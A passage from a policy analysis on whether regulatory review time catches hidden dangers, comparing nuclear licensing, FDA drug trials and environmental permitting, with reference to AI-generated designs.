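The power to stop worked here, as the NRC staff refused to move on even though utilities were waiting to build AP1000s. Westinghouse strengthened the design and ran tests, and the ACRS eventually accepted it (Westinghouse, *ACRS Concludes AP1000 Maintains Robustness of Previously Certified Design and is Safe*). John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, dissented in 2010 because some sections of the wall still seemed too brittle to him. In May 2011, after the commissioners had approved a draft of the certification,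 the NRC (2011) announced that further checks had uncovered more technical issues, which Westinghouse would have to resolve before final approval. The NRC gave that approval in December 2011, 55 months after the application.

An eighteen-month limit counted from the application would have expired in November 2008, a month after the staff started asking about the wall. They would have known something was wrong but had no test results, so they would have had to either refuse the amendment or approve it on a promise of later testing. The faults uncovered in 2011 are stronger evidence for a long review, since they emerged four years in, after most of the work was supposedly done.

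The licensing process also helped cause the problem. Westinghouse changed the building partly to meet a new NRC rule on aircraft impacts, and *Unintended Consequences*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, blames that rule for the trouble with the structure. Changes made to satisfy reviewers can introduce new faults, so reviewers need enough time to examine those changes too.

### San Onofre's steam generators

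Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor. Clean water boils around them, and the steam drives the turbines. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made the new generators. Each had 377 more tubes than the one it replaced and a different internal structure.

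American rules let the owner of a licensed plant change it without asking the NRC first if the change passes a set of tests. One test is that the change must not make an accident more than minimally more likely. Edison decided that most of the replacement passed. It asked the NRC to approve some related changes to the licence but did not submit the whole new design for review.

On 31 January 2012, after about eleven months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. Instruments detected the radioactivity, and operators shut the reactor down. Very little radiation escaped. Inspectors found that fast-moving steam had made tubes vibrate and wear against each other, and eight tubes later failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi's computer model had predicted steam speeds several times too low. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and neither reactor restarted. Edison closed the plant permanently in June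 2013.

No examination found this fault before the plant ran, so there was no long review that a shorter one could have replaced. A full licence review might have caught it, but only if the staff had checked Mitsubishi's steam speeds with a different model, as NRC investigators did after the leak. The danger was close to hidden because designers had not seen this type of vibration in such generators before, so the tube supports did little to prevent it. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that inspectors had missed a chance in 2009 to notice weaknesses in Edison's reasons for not seeking approval.

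The prospect of a licence review may even have made the design worse. Mitsubishi's own investigation recorded that the designers had considered changes to reduce the risk of wear, but that one drawback was that these might make it harder to justify the replacement without a licence amendment. Both companies denied knowingly accepting an unsafe design. Still, an owner who can avoid a review by keeping a change small has a reason to avoid improvements that would make it look large. The premise of Passage can therefore fail even in one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country, if the applicant decides whether a change needs review. An AI-generated component for an existing plant might avoid review this way much more easily than an entire AI-generated reactor.

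These cases cannot show what share of dangerous faults licensing catches. Faults that reviewers missed and that never caused an accident leave no record, and testing would have revealed many of the faults they caught anyway. The cases do suggest that the length of a review matters less than whether the right people examine the right part of the design and can insist on tests, although the AP1000 and NuScale reviews needed much of their time for tests and redesign.

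### The drive for faster licensing

Reformers have wanted shorter reviews for years. In *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, the Breakthrough Institute pointed out that NuScale's reactor is a smaller, simpler version of a type the NRC has regulated for decades, and worried that less familiar reactors would have an even harder time in review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) proposed reviews of 18 to 24 months, with better applications and perhaps only one ACRS review.

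Congress took up much of this in the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024. The Act lowers the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for the NRC's time and requires the agency to carry out its mission without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. It also sets targets of 18 months for the staff's review and 25 months for the final decision on some combined licences, where a company wants to build an already approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. These targets are fairly easy to defend because most of the examination has already taken place.

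Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, goes further by requiring the NRC to set an eighteen-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. The order also gave the NRC eighteen months, until November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations, and news reports sometimes confuse the two deadlines. The limit on application decisions matters more here because it applies to unfamiliar designs too, and it covers the ACRS review and the commissioners' decision as well as the staff's work.

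The staff took eighteen months to complete the safety evaluation alone for TerraPower's construction permit. In March 2026, the ACRS went through a draft letter on its recent reviews, including TerraPower's (transcript in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). The draft supported faster reviews but warned that many construction permit applications lacked enough analysis and detail to support a robust safety case. Much of the work therefore moves to the operating licence stage, when the company has usually spent heavily on construction and is harder to stop. The draft also said that some applicants were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough justification, which could make an accident more likely.

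### The rules of 2026

On 22 October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule on reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised and tested. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order. A company applying for a commercial licence can now use the earlier authorisation as evidence that the reactor's safety features work. It must explain how that evidence meets the NRC's requirements and address any changes, such as a different site or design. The NRC issued guidance on 23 November, but *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) notes that it is voluntary and covers only selected areas.

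This rule mainly removes examination time. That is harmless where a second group of engineers would only have repeated good work, but a second group sometimes finds what the first one missed, as the ACRS did with NuScale. The executive order calls for the NRC to look only at new risks and not revisit those the other departments have addressed, as the NRC acknowledges in the rule. But the rule could add observation time if it encourages companies to run a demonstration reactor before they seek a commercial licence, which would be close to what Collingridge recommended.

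The observation time it adds depends on what the demonstrations involve. Many would come from the Energy Department's reactor pilot programme, which began in 2025 and lets companies build test reactors under the department's authority instead of an NRC licence. The department chose eleven projects that August, aiming for at least three reactors to start a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Starting a chain reaction confirms the physics of the core but provides very little evidence of how a pipe, pump or weld will hold up over several years at full power. A short demonstration would therefore not reveal the slow corrosion in the earlier example.

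The second rule, which the NRC announced on 30 October, changes contested hearings. Hearings used to begin in earnest only after staff had finished their technical review, and they often lasted years. Judges will now start as soon as practicable after they admit an objection, while staff are still working on the review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency expects most cases to take about a year. The rule applies to hearing opportunities that open at least 30 days after its publication.

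This change is the easiest to defend because most of the time it saves is waiting time. But objectors will have to develop their case before the staff publish a final safety evaluation, and with less to read, they may miss faults that the final version would have helped them see.

The NRC announced a narrower role for the ACRS on 12 November and published the rule on 17 November. Comments close on 17 December, and the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections force the agency to withdraw it. The committee is to concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. According to Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, the committee will also stop reviewing licence renewals automatically and will need the commissioners' approval to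 start general safety studies. Gayed puts the saving at 87.5 hours of review per renewal, or roughly two weeks of one person's work, with 85 renewals expected.

This removes examination time, though perhaps not much for new reactors. NuScale's design was the first of its kind, so its boron problem would probably still have come before the committee. But somebody has to decide early what counts as novel or significant, and NuScale had declared the problem impossible. The committee plans to make its own early survey of each application, which should help. Losing the freedom to start studies seems worse than losing the hours on renewals, because members could use that freedom to ask a question that neither the company nor the regulator had thought of.

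The largest change, a general overhaul of the NRC's reactor rules proposed in mid-2026, was still pending in late October, when the test-data rule became final. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a 553-page rulemaking. It covers oversight as well as licensing, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, so it could affect all three kinds of time. Cuts to inspection would deserve the most attention, since inspectors see the actual plant, not just the plan. A separate proposal from May 2026 would create a simpler licensing route for very small reactors and others with similar risks.

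### Whether the standards have changed

The NRC says it is changing the licensing process, but applicants must still meet the same safety requirements and its staff must still judge independently whether they do. The agency argues that evidence already proven should not have to be proven again, that hearings can run alongside other work, and that the ACRS is most useful on new problems. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new role and says in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that it reflects the committee's mission. The ACRS had already stopped reviewing every chapter of each application, and it said in its March draft that complete, good-quality applications make a quick review possible.

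NuScale's first review lost months to late answers and unfinished designs, and people found the reactor's boron problem when they concentrated on a few important subjects. The second review took about half as long, and there is no sign so far that the staff missed anything serious.

Critics reply that a safety standard protects people only if reviewers have the time and independence to apply it. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said in December 2025 that the NRC had rushed TerraPower's review to meet a political timetable. He argued that the staff could finish so quickly only by playing down serious questions or leaving them for the operating licence, when it might be too late to correct the design. One question was whether the reactor, whose sodium coolant burns in air, can do without the heavy containment building that conventional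 plants have. Lyman had also argued in 2020 that the boron finding undermined NuScale's claim that its reactor could shut down safely without operators. NuScale had used that claim to argue for smaller emergency zones and lighter security, so doubt about the claim weakened the case for relaxing those protections.

The critics also doubt that the agency is still free to refuse. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and another executive order that year put independent regulators' major rules under White House review. The administration sets the deadlines and also wants many new reactors quickly. Staff who know this may hesitate to send a design back, as their predecessors did with the AP1000 in 2009, even if nobody tells them to approve it.

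Critics of the test-data rule object that the Energy Department promotes reactors as well as authorising them. National Public Radio reported in January 2026 that the department had privately rewritten its safety and security orders for the pilot programme, cutting hundreds of pages and loosening some requirements. If the NRC then accepts a design partly because the department authorised it, weaker standards could enter commercial licensing without any change to the NRC's own standards. The NRC says it will evaluate each commercial project independently, but the executive order discourages it from reopening the questions where independent review would matter most.

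The critics' argument is stronger for unfamiliar designs. The NRC can probably halve the calendar time for reviewing a second copy of a known reactor while cutting little besides waiting. For a first-of-a-kind reactor, staff could see less evidence before construction starts even if the written standards stay the same. A design-only AI would make this harder to notice, because it could produce the complete, well-organised application that reviewers associate with a safe and quick review even if its list of possible accidents had left something out.

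## What only time in use reveals: drug trials and approval

The FDA's reviewers judge a new drug mainly by what happened to the people who took it in trials, because nobody can yet calculate its effects in the human body the way engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its drawings. Drug approval tests the premise of Notice differently from nuclear licensing, because most of the protection comes from observation time. Trials catch many dangers that no reviewer could find on paper, but they miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Simple arithmetic shows how rare or slow a harm must be for a trial to miss it.

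### The trial phases

A company first tests a drug in cells and animals and sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object before human trials begin. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The lengths and success rates below are averages for 2011 to 2020, published in 2021 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

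| Stage | Typical number of people | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000, sometimes far more | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

About 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, based on multiplying the success rates. Richard Harrison counted the reasons companies gave for failures in phases 2 and 3 between 2013 and 2015, and found that about half were lack of effect and only a quarter were safety.

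Starting drug trials with small groups limits the damage when a drug turns out to be dangerous. In London in 2006, six healthy men received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, which had looked safe in animals. All six had multiple organ failure within a day. They survived, and the trial stopped. Small early trials fit Collingridge's advice.

The average lengths overstate how long patients are observed. Phase 3 includes months of recruiting patients and analysing results, and each patient may take the drug for only part of it. Under an international guideline from 1994, which the FDA adopted, a drug for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening should be tested on about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and at least 100 for a year. Companies often test far more people than this, but seldom for many years.

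### The rule of three

If n patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the drug may still cause it in some people. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so the highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/n.

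If 3,000 patients take the drug and none develop liver failure, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if ten million people later take it, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 cases. If 30,000 trial patients took the drug with no cases, the limit would fall to 1 in 10,000, which still allows for nearly 1,000 cases among the ten million.

These are favourable examples. Only patients who take the drug count, so a trial of 3,000 people with half of them on placebo gives a limit of 1 in 500. The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise a single case as caused by the drug, which is reasonable for a very unusual illness but not for heart attacks. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year anyway and the drug raises this to 1.2%, researchers would need roughly 43,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among ten million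 users, the drug would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks a year.

More patients cannot make up for a trial that is too short. If a harm takes at least 18 months of treatment to appear, a 12-month trial will show no cases, whether it has 3,000 patients or three million. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the risk, but only for the first year. A one-year trial of 30,000 patients and a three-year trial of 10,000 both give 30,000 patient-years of observation, but only the longer trial includes time in which the harm could appear, 15,000 patient-years in all.

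For a delayed harm like this, or for the corroding pipe in the reactor, shortening the lead time reduces protection more than proportionally. If the harm takes 18 months to appear, a 36-month trial leaves 18 months to observe it, a 24-month trial leaves six, and an 18-month trial leaves none.

### Harms that appeared late

The painkiller Vioxx is a real example of roughly this kind. The FDA approved it in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a three-year trial of about 2,600 patients, in which those on Vioxx had nearly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo. Merck said the difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug before it was withdrawn.

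Critics later argued that the risk had begun sooner. Merck also had evidence of the danger four years before it acted. In a trial of about 8,000 patients that it published in 2000, people on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as people on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and the ambiguity of the evidence helped to keep Vioxx on sale.

Serious risks often emerge years after approval. The FDA's most prominent label warning is the boxed, or "black box," warning. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a study in which half of new black box warnings came more than seven years after a drug's launch. Over 25 years, a drug had about a 20% chance of getting such a warning or leaving the market. The risk seems to be higher for drugs that people take for a long time. In *Postmarketing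 safety of orphan drugs*, which covers treatments for rare diseases, drugs approved for long-term use had serious safety events at about 2.7 times the rate of the others.

When the FDA approves a drug, it knows that its evidence is incomplete. Of the 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that it approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one study that the company still had to do, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. In effect, the agency postpones some of the observation until the drug can already do harm on a large scale. This is easier to defend for a drug than for a reactor, because doctors can stop prescribing a drug within a day.

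### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the best-known case of a slow regulator protecting the public. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States as a sedative. The West German company Grünenthal had been selling it since October 1957, and doctors in many countries were giving it to pregnant women for nausea. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

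Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought Merrell's evidence on absorption and long-term toxicity was poor, and in November Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, the 60 days started again and Kelsey found the new evidence inadequate. Merrell contacted the agency about fifty times to press for a decision.

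In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling after months on thalidomide. Merrell had not mentioned this. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus, and in May she asked the company for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had no good evidence. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it within two weeks, and Merrell gave up its American application the following March.

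About fourteen and a half months passed between the application and the German withdrawal. Scrutiny probably filled only a small part of that time, in bursts of a few weeks after each submission. It revealed gaps in the evidence and led Kelsey to the right question, but it did not reveal the birth defects. Doctors discovered those because women abroad had taken the drug for four years. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide, and many died in infancy. The rest of the American delay protected people mainly because the drug's use in other countries served, in effect, as the trial.

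If every country had waited fourteen months, the wait alone would not have revealed the birth defects thalidomide caused. Somebody would have had to test the drug in a suitable pregnant animal. Researchers saw malformations when they tested it in rabbits in 1962, but rats, a common choice at the time, mostly do not show them. The first reactor built to an AI's design would be in the same position as thalidomide in 1957, with no operating record from abroad to consult.

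Thalidomide also reached American patients without approval. The rules let Merrell give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with very little supervision, and it sent more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors. About 20,000 Americans took the drug. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the country, including some to women who had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey's persistence had prevented a far larger disaster, but under the law at the time, a less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that requires the FDA to actively approve a drug before it is sold, requires evidence that the drug works, and tightens control of trials.

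### Do faster reviews miss more dangers?

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. It aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

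In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard tested whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had about 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black box warning. The estimates were very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Carpenter's explanation, reported by Harvard University (2008), was that deadlines speed up approval but leave many decisions to the last moment.

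FDA economists said they could not reproduce the figures from the agency's records. As Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported, an FDA official also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The drugs in the comparison group may therefore have been unusual in other ways. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, told reporters that the FDA "won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News.

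Carpenter admitted some of the errors but said that the FDA's records also contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems. Carpenter kept the original conclusion, and a larger 2012 study with other colleagues again found more problems among such drugs. The Harvard team proposed relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

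In a broader study published in 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety announcements. Of the 222 products, 71 had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The table compares how often these events happened in particular groups of products, after adjusting for other characteristics.

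| Group of products | Rate of safety events compared with other products |
|---|---|
| Approved close to a deadline | 1.9 times |
| Given accelerated approval | 2.2 times |
| Reviewed in less than 200 days | 0.46 times |

The last row appears to conflict with the idea that a longer review is always safer. The most likely explanation is that reviewers decide quickly when the evidence is clear and take longer over difficult drugs, which end up near the deadline. If so, the length of a review partly reflects how worrying the drug is. Neither study shows what would happen if the FDA reviewed the difficult drugs in 200 days too.

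Accelerated approval saves time differently, by letting a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company can therefore apply with smaller or shorter trials. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

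Some of this difference may come from closer monitoring, since the FDA requires further trials of drugs that get accelerated approval, and those trials can reveal more problems. Even so, the studies suggest that reducing observation time is more dangerous than quickly reviewing a drug that already has good evidence.

### Operation Warp Speed

A government can save a lot of time without making trials smaller, as the American vaccine programme of 2020 showed. Companies normally protect their investors by waiting for good phase 2 results before they pay for phase 3, and for good phase 3 results before they build large factories. Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, paid several companies to build production lines and make doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away.

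Companies also overlapped the trial phases, and the FDA examined data as they arrived. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, began phase 3 on 27 July and received emergency authorisation on 18 December. Pfizer paid for its own development but had a government order worth $1.95 billion if its vaccine succeeded. The phase 3 trials were larger than usual, with about 30,000 people for Moderna and 44,000 for Pfizer, half of them on placebo. High infection rates let researchers soon see whether the vaccines worked, and scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for years.

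The programme did cut observation time. The FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, which was reasonable when each month of waiting meant many more deaths. But the main side effects discovered later were rare rather than slow to appear. In boys aged 16 and 17, the second Pfizer dose caused about 106 cases of heart muscle inflammation per million doses. Even if all 22,000 vaccinated people in the Pfizer trial had been boys of that age, researchers would have expected only two or three cases. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, six months after authorisation.

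Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous type of blood clot in about four people per million. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed some 750,000 vaccinated people to rule out a rate that high. One vaccinated volunteer had such a clot during the trial, but a single case was not enough to establish the cause. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021 and recommended a pause on 13 April, after doctors reported six cases among nearly seven million doses.

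Since these clots usually appeared within about two weeks of the injection, running the same trial for another year would have revealed almost nothing more. Monitoring detected the problem six and a half weeks after authorisation, and the government could halt vaccinations within a day. The power to stop use this quickly is a strong safeguard, but it works only if a product reaches people one dose at a time.

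### The priority vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which gives a company a target review time of one to two months for one product. The usual target is six to ten months, plus an initial check of the application. The product has to serve a national priority, which can be medical, such as a new treatment for a neglected disease, or economic, such as lower prices or American manufacturing. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that the legal standards for safety and effectiveness are the same as for any other product.

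McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026) reports that the FDA has granted 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, including five since Makary left in May 2026. The programme brought approval of several drugs forward by eight months or more. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) reported that the first four approvals came within two months, while the FDA took four months to reject a fifth drug, bitopertin, a treatment for a rare blood disorder.

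Review times depend heavily on the start date used to measure them. Orforglipron, a weight-loss pill that Eli Lilly sells as Foundayo, was the first entirely new molecule approved with a voucher. FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026) gives the drug's review time as 50 days.

| Starting point | Days until approval on 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| FDA announces the voucher, 6 November 2025 | 146 |
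| FDA receives the application, 20 January 2026 | 71 |
| FDA formally files the application, February 2026 | 50 |

The FDA also plans for about 60 days of work with the company before an application arrives, so its staff start examining the evidence earlier than the official figure implies. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that wants the programme to end, found an average of 102 days between voucher and approval for the first seven products. This average is also a poor measure of how long examination takes, because one cancer drug was approved three days after its voucher, so staff must have done the work beforehand.

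Makary attributed the speed to "cutting idle time", which surely explains some of it. But seven current or recent staff members told the Associated Press (2026) that the examination itself was also cut. Reviewers normally have 60 days to check that an application is complete. Lilly asked for this check to be done in one week, and the agency allowed two. One person said that important chemical data on the pill seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told staff they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme was legal.

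The same staff members said that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and that the scientists who had reviewed the drug had no vote. In the FDA's description, the relevant scientific centre makes the decision. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told the news agency that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one or two months. A fifth of the drug centre's staff had left over the previous year, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. AI tools may help the remaining reviewers read faster, but they do not provide the evidence that comes from patients taking a drug for another year.

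Reviewers did slow down when they found something worrying. Internal documents seen by Reuters show that they delayed a decision on Tzield, Sanofi's diabetes drug, by more than a month because of a patient's death and other serious side effects. They also extended the review of bitopertin over doubts about the trial data and the drug's potential for abuse, and the agency later rejected it. These cases are evidence that a short review target does not always prevent regulators from delaying or rejecting a drug.

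The programme may now be over. McGovern cites a Reuters report of 12 November 2026 that the FDA has shelved it, although the health department says the pilot is continuing. The agency has granted no vouchers since Makary left, and career scientists again set the timetable for the nine products still waiting. Pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) quotes the report's description of the council that oversaw the reviews as having "gone dormant". Lead time can evidently grow again after an agency has cut it, at least when the cut depended on one official and Congress had not written it into law.

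It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed anything, as orforglipron shows. The two trials behind its approval lasted 72 weeks (about 16.5 months), so neither could have revealed a harm that begins after 18 months. The FDA's approval letter requires nine further studies. One, a trial of the pill's effects on the heart and liver, was already under way, and its final report was due in July 2026. On the ordinary timetable, the FDA would have had until January 2027 to decide and could have read that report first. Eli Lilly's *Lilly's oral GLP-1, Foundayo (orforglipron), demonstrated cardiovascular safety alongside sustained A1C reduction* (2026) reported reassuring results for the heart. But patients had been able to buy the pill for months by the time the company presented the details in September.

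Another of the required studies will take longer than any plausible review could have. The pill carries a boxed warning about thyroid tumours, and Lilly must track cases of a rare thyroid cancer across the United States for at least 15 years. The final report is due in August 2043. Public Citizen's *The New GLP-1 Drug Orforglipron (FOUNDAYO) for Weight Loss* advises people not to take the drug for its first seven years on the market, because the long-term evidence does not exist yet. People who follow this advice will depend on others taking the drug in the meantime to produce that evidence.

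## Environmental permitting and the power to stop a project

The federal environmental review of a large project usually takes longer than the FDA's review of a new drug. Anyone can read it, outside experts can comment on it, and opponents can challenge it in court. But the reviewers look mainly for effects on air, water, land and wildlife and largely take the engineering as given, so they could miss a dangerous plan. NEPA, the law behind these reviews, has never required anyone to cancel a project. Opponents could delay one by proving that its review was inadequate, until Congress took most of that power away in December 2026.

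### What NEPA requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) dates from 1970 and applies when a federal agency builds something, pays for it or gives a company a permit. A privately funded project that needs no federal permit is not covered. For routine work such as resurfacing a road, agencies rely on a "categorical exclusion" and write very little. If they are unsure whether the effects will be significant, they write an environmental assessment. If they expect significant effects, they write an environmental impact statement, which describes the foreseeable effects and compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, has estimated that exclusions cover about 95% of cases and impact statements fewer than 1%.

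Traditionally, an agency preparing a statement asks for comments on what to study, publishes a draft, asks for comments again, and answers them in the final version. The Environmental Protection Agency, wildlife agencies, states, tribes, neighbours and campaign groups take part, and some of them know things the agency doesn't, such as which fields flood every spring. But the statute guarantees the public only the first request for comments. CEQ's regulations required the second, and several departments made it optional after CEQ withdrew those regulations in 2025.

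The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The 2026 act makes this explicit with the words "Nothing in this Act mandates a particular outcome" (U.S. Senate, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). The power to stop a project therefore lies in the agency's decision to grant or refuse a permit after the environmental review, often under a different law, rather than in the review itself.

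The power to stop a project came mostly from the courts. Opponents could ask a judge to set aside an approval by arguing that the review behind it was inadequate, and until this month they had six years to do so. If they won, the judge usually set the approval aside until the agency had corrected the review.

One such case involved alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive weedkiller. The Department of Agriculture approved it in 2005 after writing only a short environmental assessment. Other growers feared that bees would carry the engineered genes into their fields, and in 2007 a federal judge ruled that the department should have written a full environmental impact statement. The judge cancelled the approval and halted most new planting. The Supreme Court overturned the planting ban in 2010 but left the approval cancelled. The department finished its statement that December and approved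 the crop again a month later, without restrictions. Outsiders had noticed a danger the department neglected and held up most new planting for nearly four years, but studying the danger did not change the department's decision.

### Review times and lawsuits

For impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018, CEQ found a median of 3.5 years from official start to final decision. The average was 4.5 years because some took far longer. By 2024 the median had fallen to 2.2 years, according to *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to House leaders from law professors who opposed the act. Some of the fall may come from agencies declaring the official start later, since the figures leave out any work done before it.

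In CEQ's earlier figures, producing the draft took nearly 60% of the time, and answering comments and finishing the statement took about a third. Much of this work is real study, including some observation, because biologists may have to survey a site in several seasons. But most of the study is of the project's surroundings. For the reactor company, specialists would model the warm water leaving the plant and count fish in the river. They would take the risk of an accident largely from the safety analysis, so if the corroding pipe was missing from that analysis, they would very probably miss it too.

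Lawsuits can add years to a project. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) examined 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. The cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency approved the project or plan, and agencies won about 80% of them. The Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, a comparison of three earlier reform bills, puts the average delay from litigation at nearly four years. The time until a case ends can overstate the delay to a project, because a company can keep building while opponents sue unless a judge stops it or its lenders become too worried to keep funding it.

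Lawsuits over NEPA decisions are rare overall but common for the biggest projects. John Ruple and Kayla Race (2020) estimated that opponents challenge about one decision in 450. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied only large energy and transport projects with full impact statements, and found that 28% faced lawsuits.

Most of the time a permit lawsuit takes is spent waiting. Judges decide whether the agency's written record supports its conclusion. They seldom accept new evidence and are even less likely to order a physical test, such as one on a pipe. A long lawsuit adds to the safety buffer mainly because it can lead to the project being halted, and the plaintiffs need to have found the danger already.

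### The Teton Dam

Finding a danger is not enough to stop a project, as the failure of the Teton Dam in Idaho shows. Congress authorised the dam in 1964, and the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department's dam-building agency, designed it. The Bureau's environmental impact statement contained very little about what would happen if the dam failed. Conservation groups sued in September 1971, before the Bureau awarded the construction contract. They argued that the statement was inadequate, but their case was mostly about fishing, wildlife, and the irrigation scheme's costs and later stages. The trial court ruled for the Bureau, and an appeals court agreed in December 1974.

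Work on the site began early in 1972. The following winter, geologists from the US Geological Survey, another Interior Department agency, drafted a warning about the site, mainly over the risk of earthquakes. One of them suggested setting up film cameras to record the flood. Their managers softened the text. The Bureau did not receive it until the summer of 1973, and kept building.

The Bureau already knew that the canyon walls were full of cracks. It planned to seal them by pumping in grout, a thin cement, and by digging deep trenches into the rock and packing them with silt. In 1974 its excavators uncovered openings large enough for a person to enter. The engineers filled some and left others that lay outside the area they had decided to seal.

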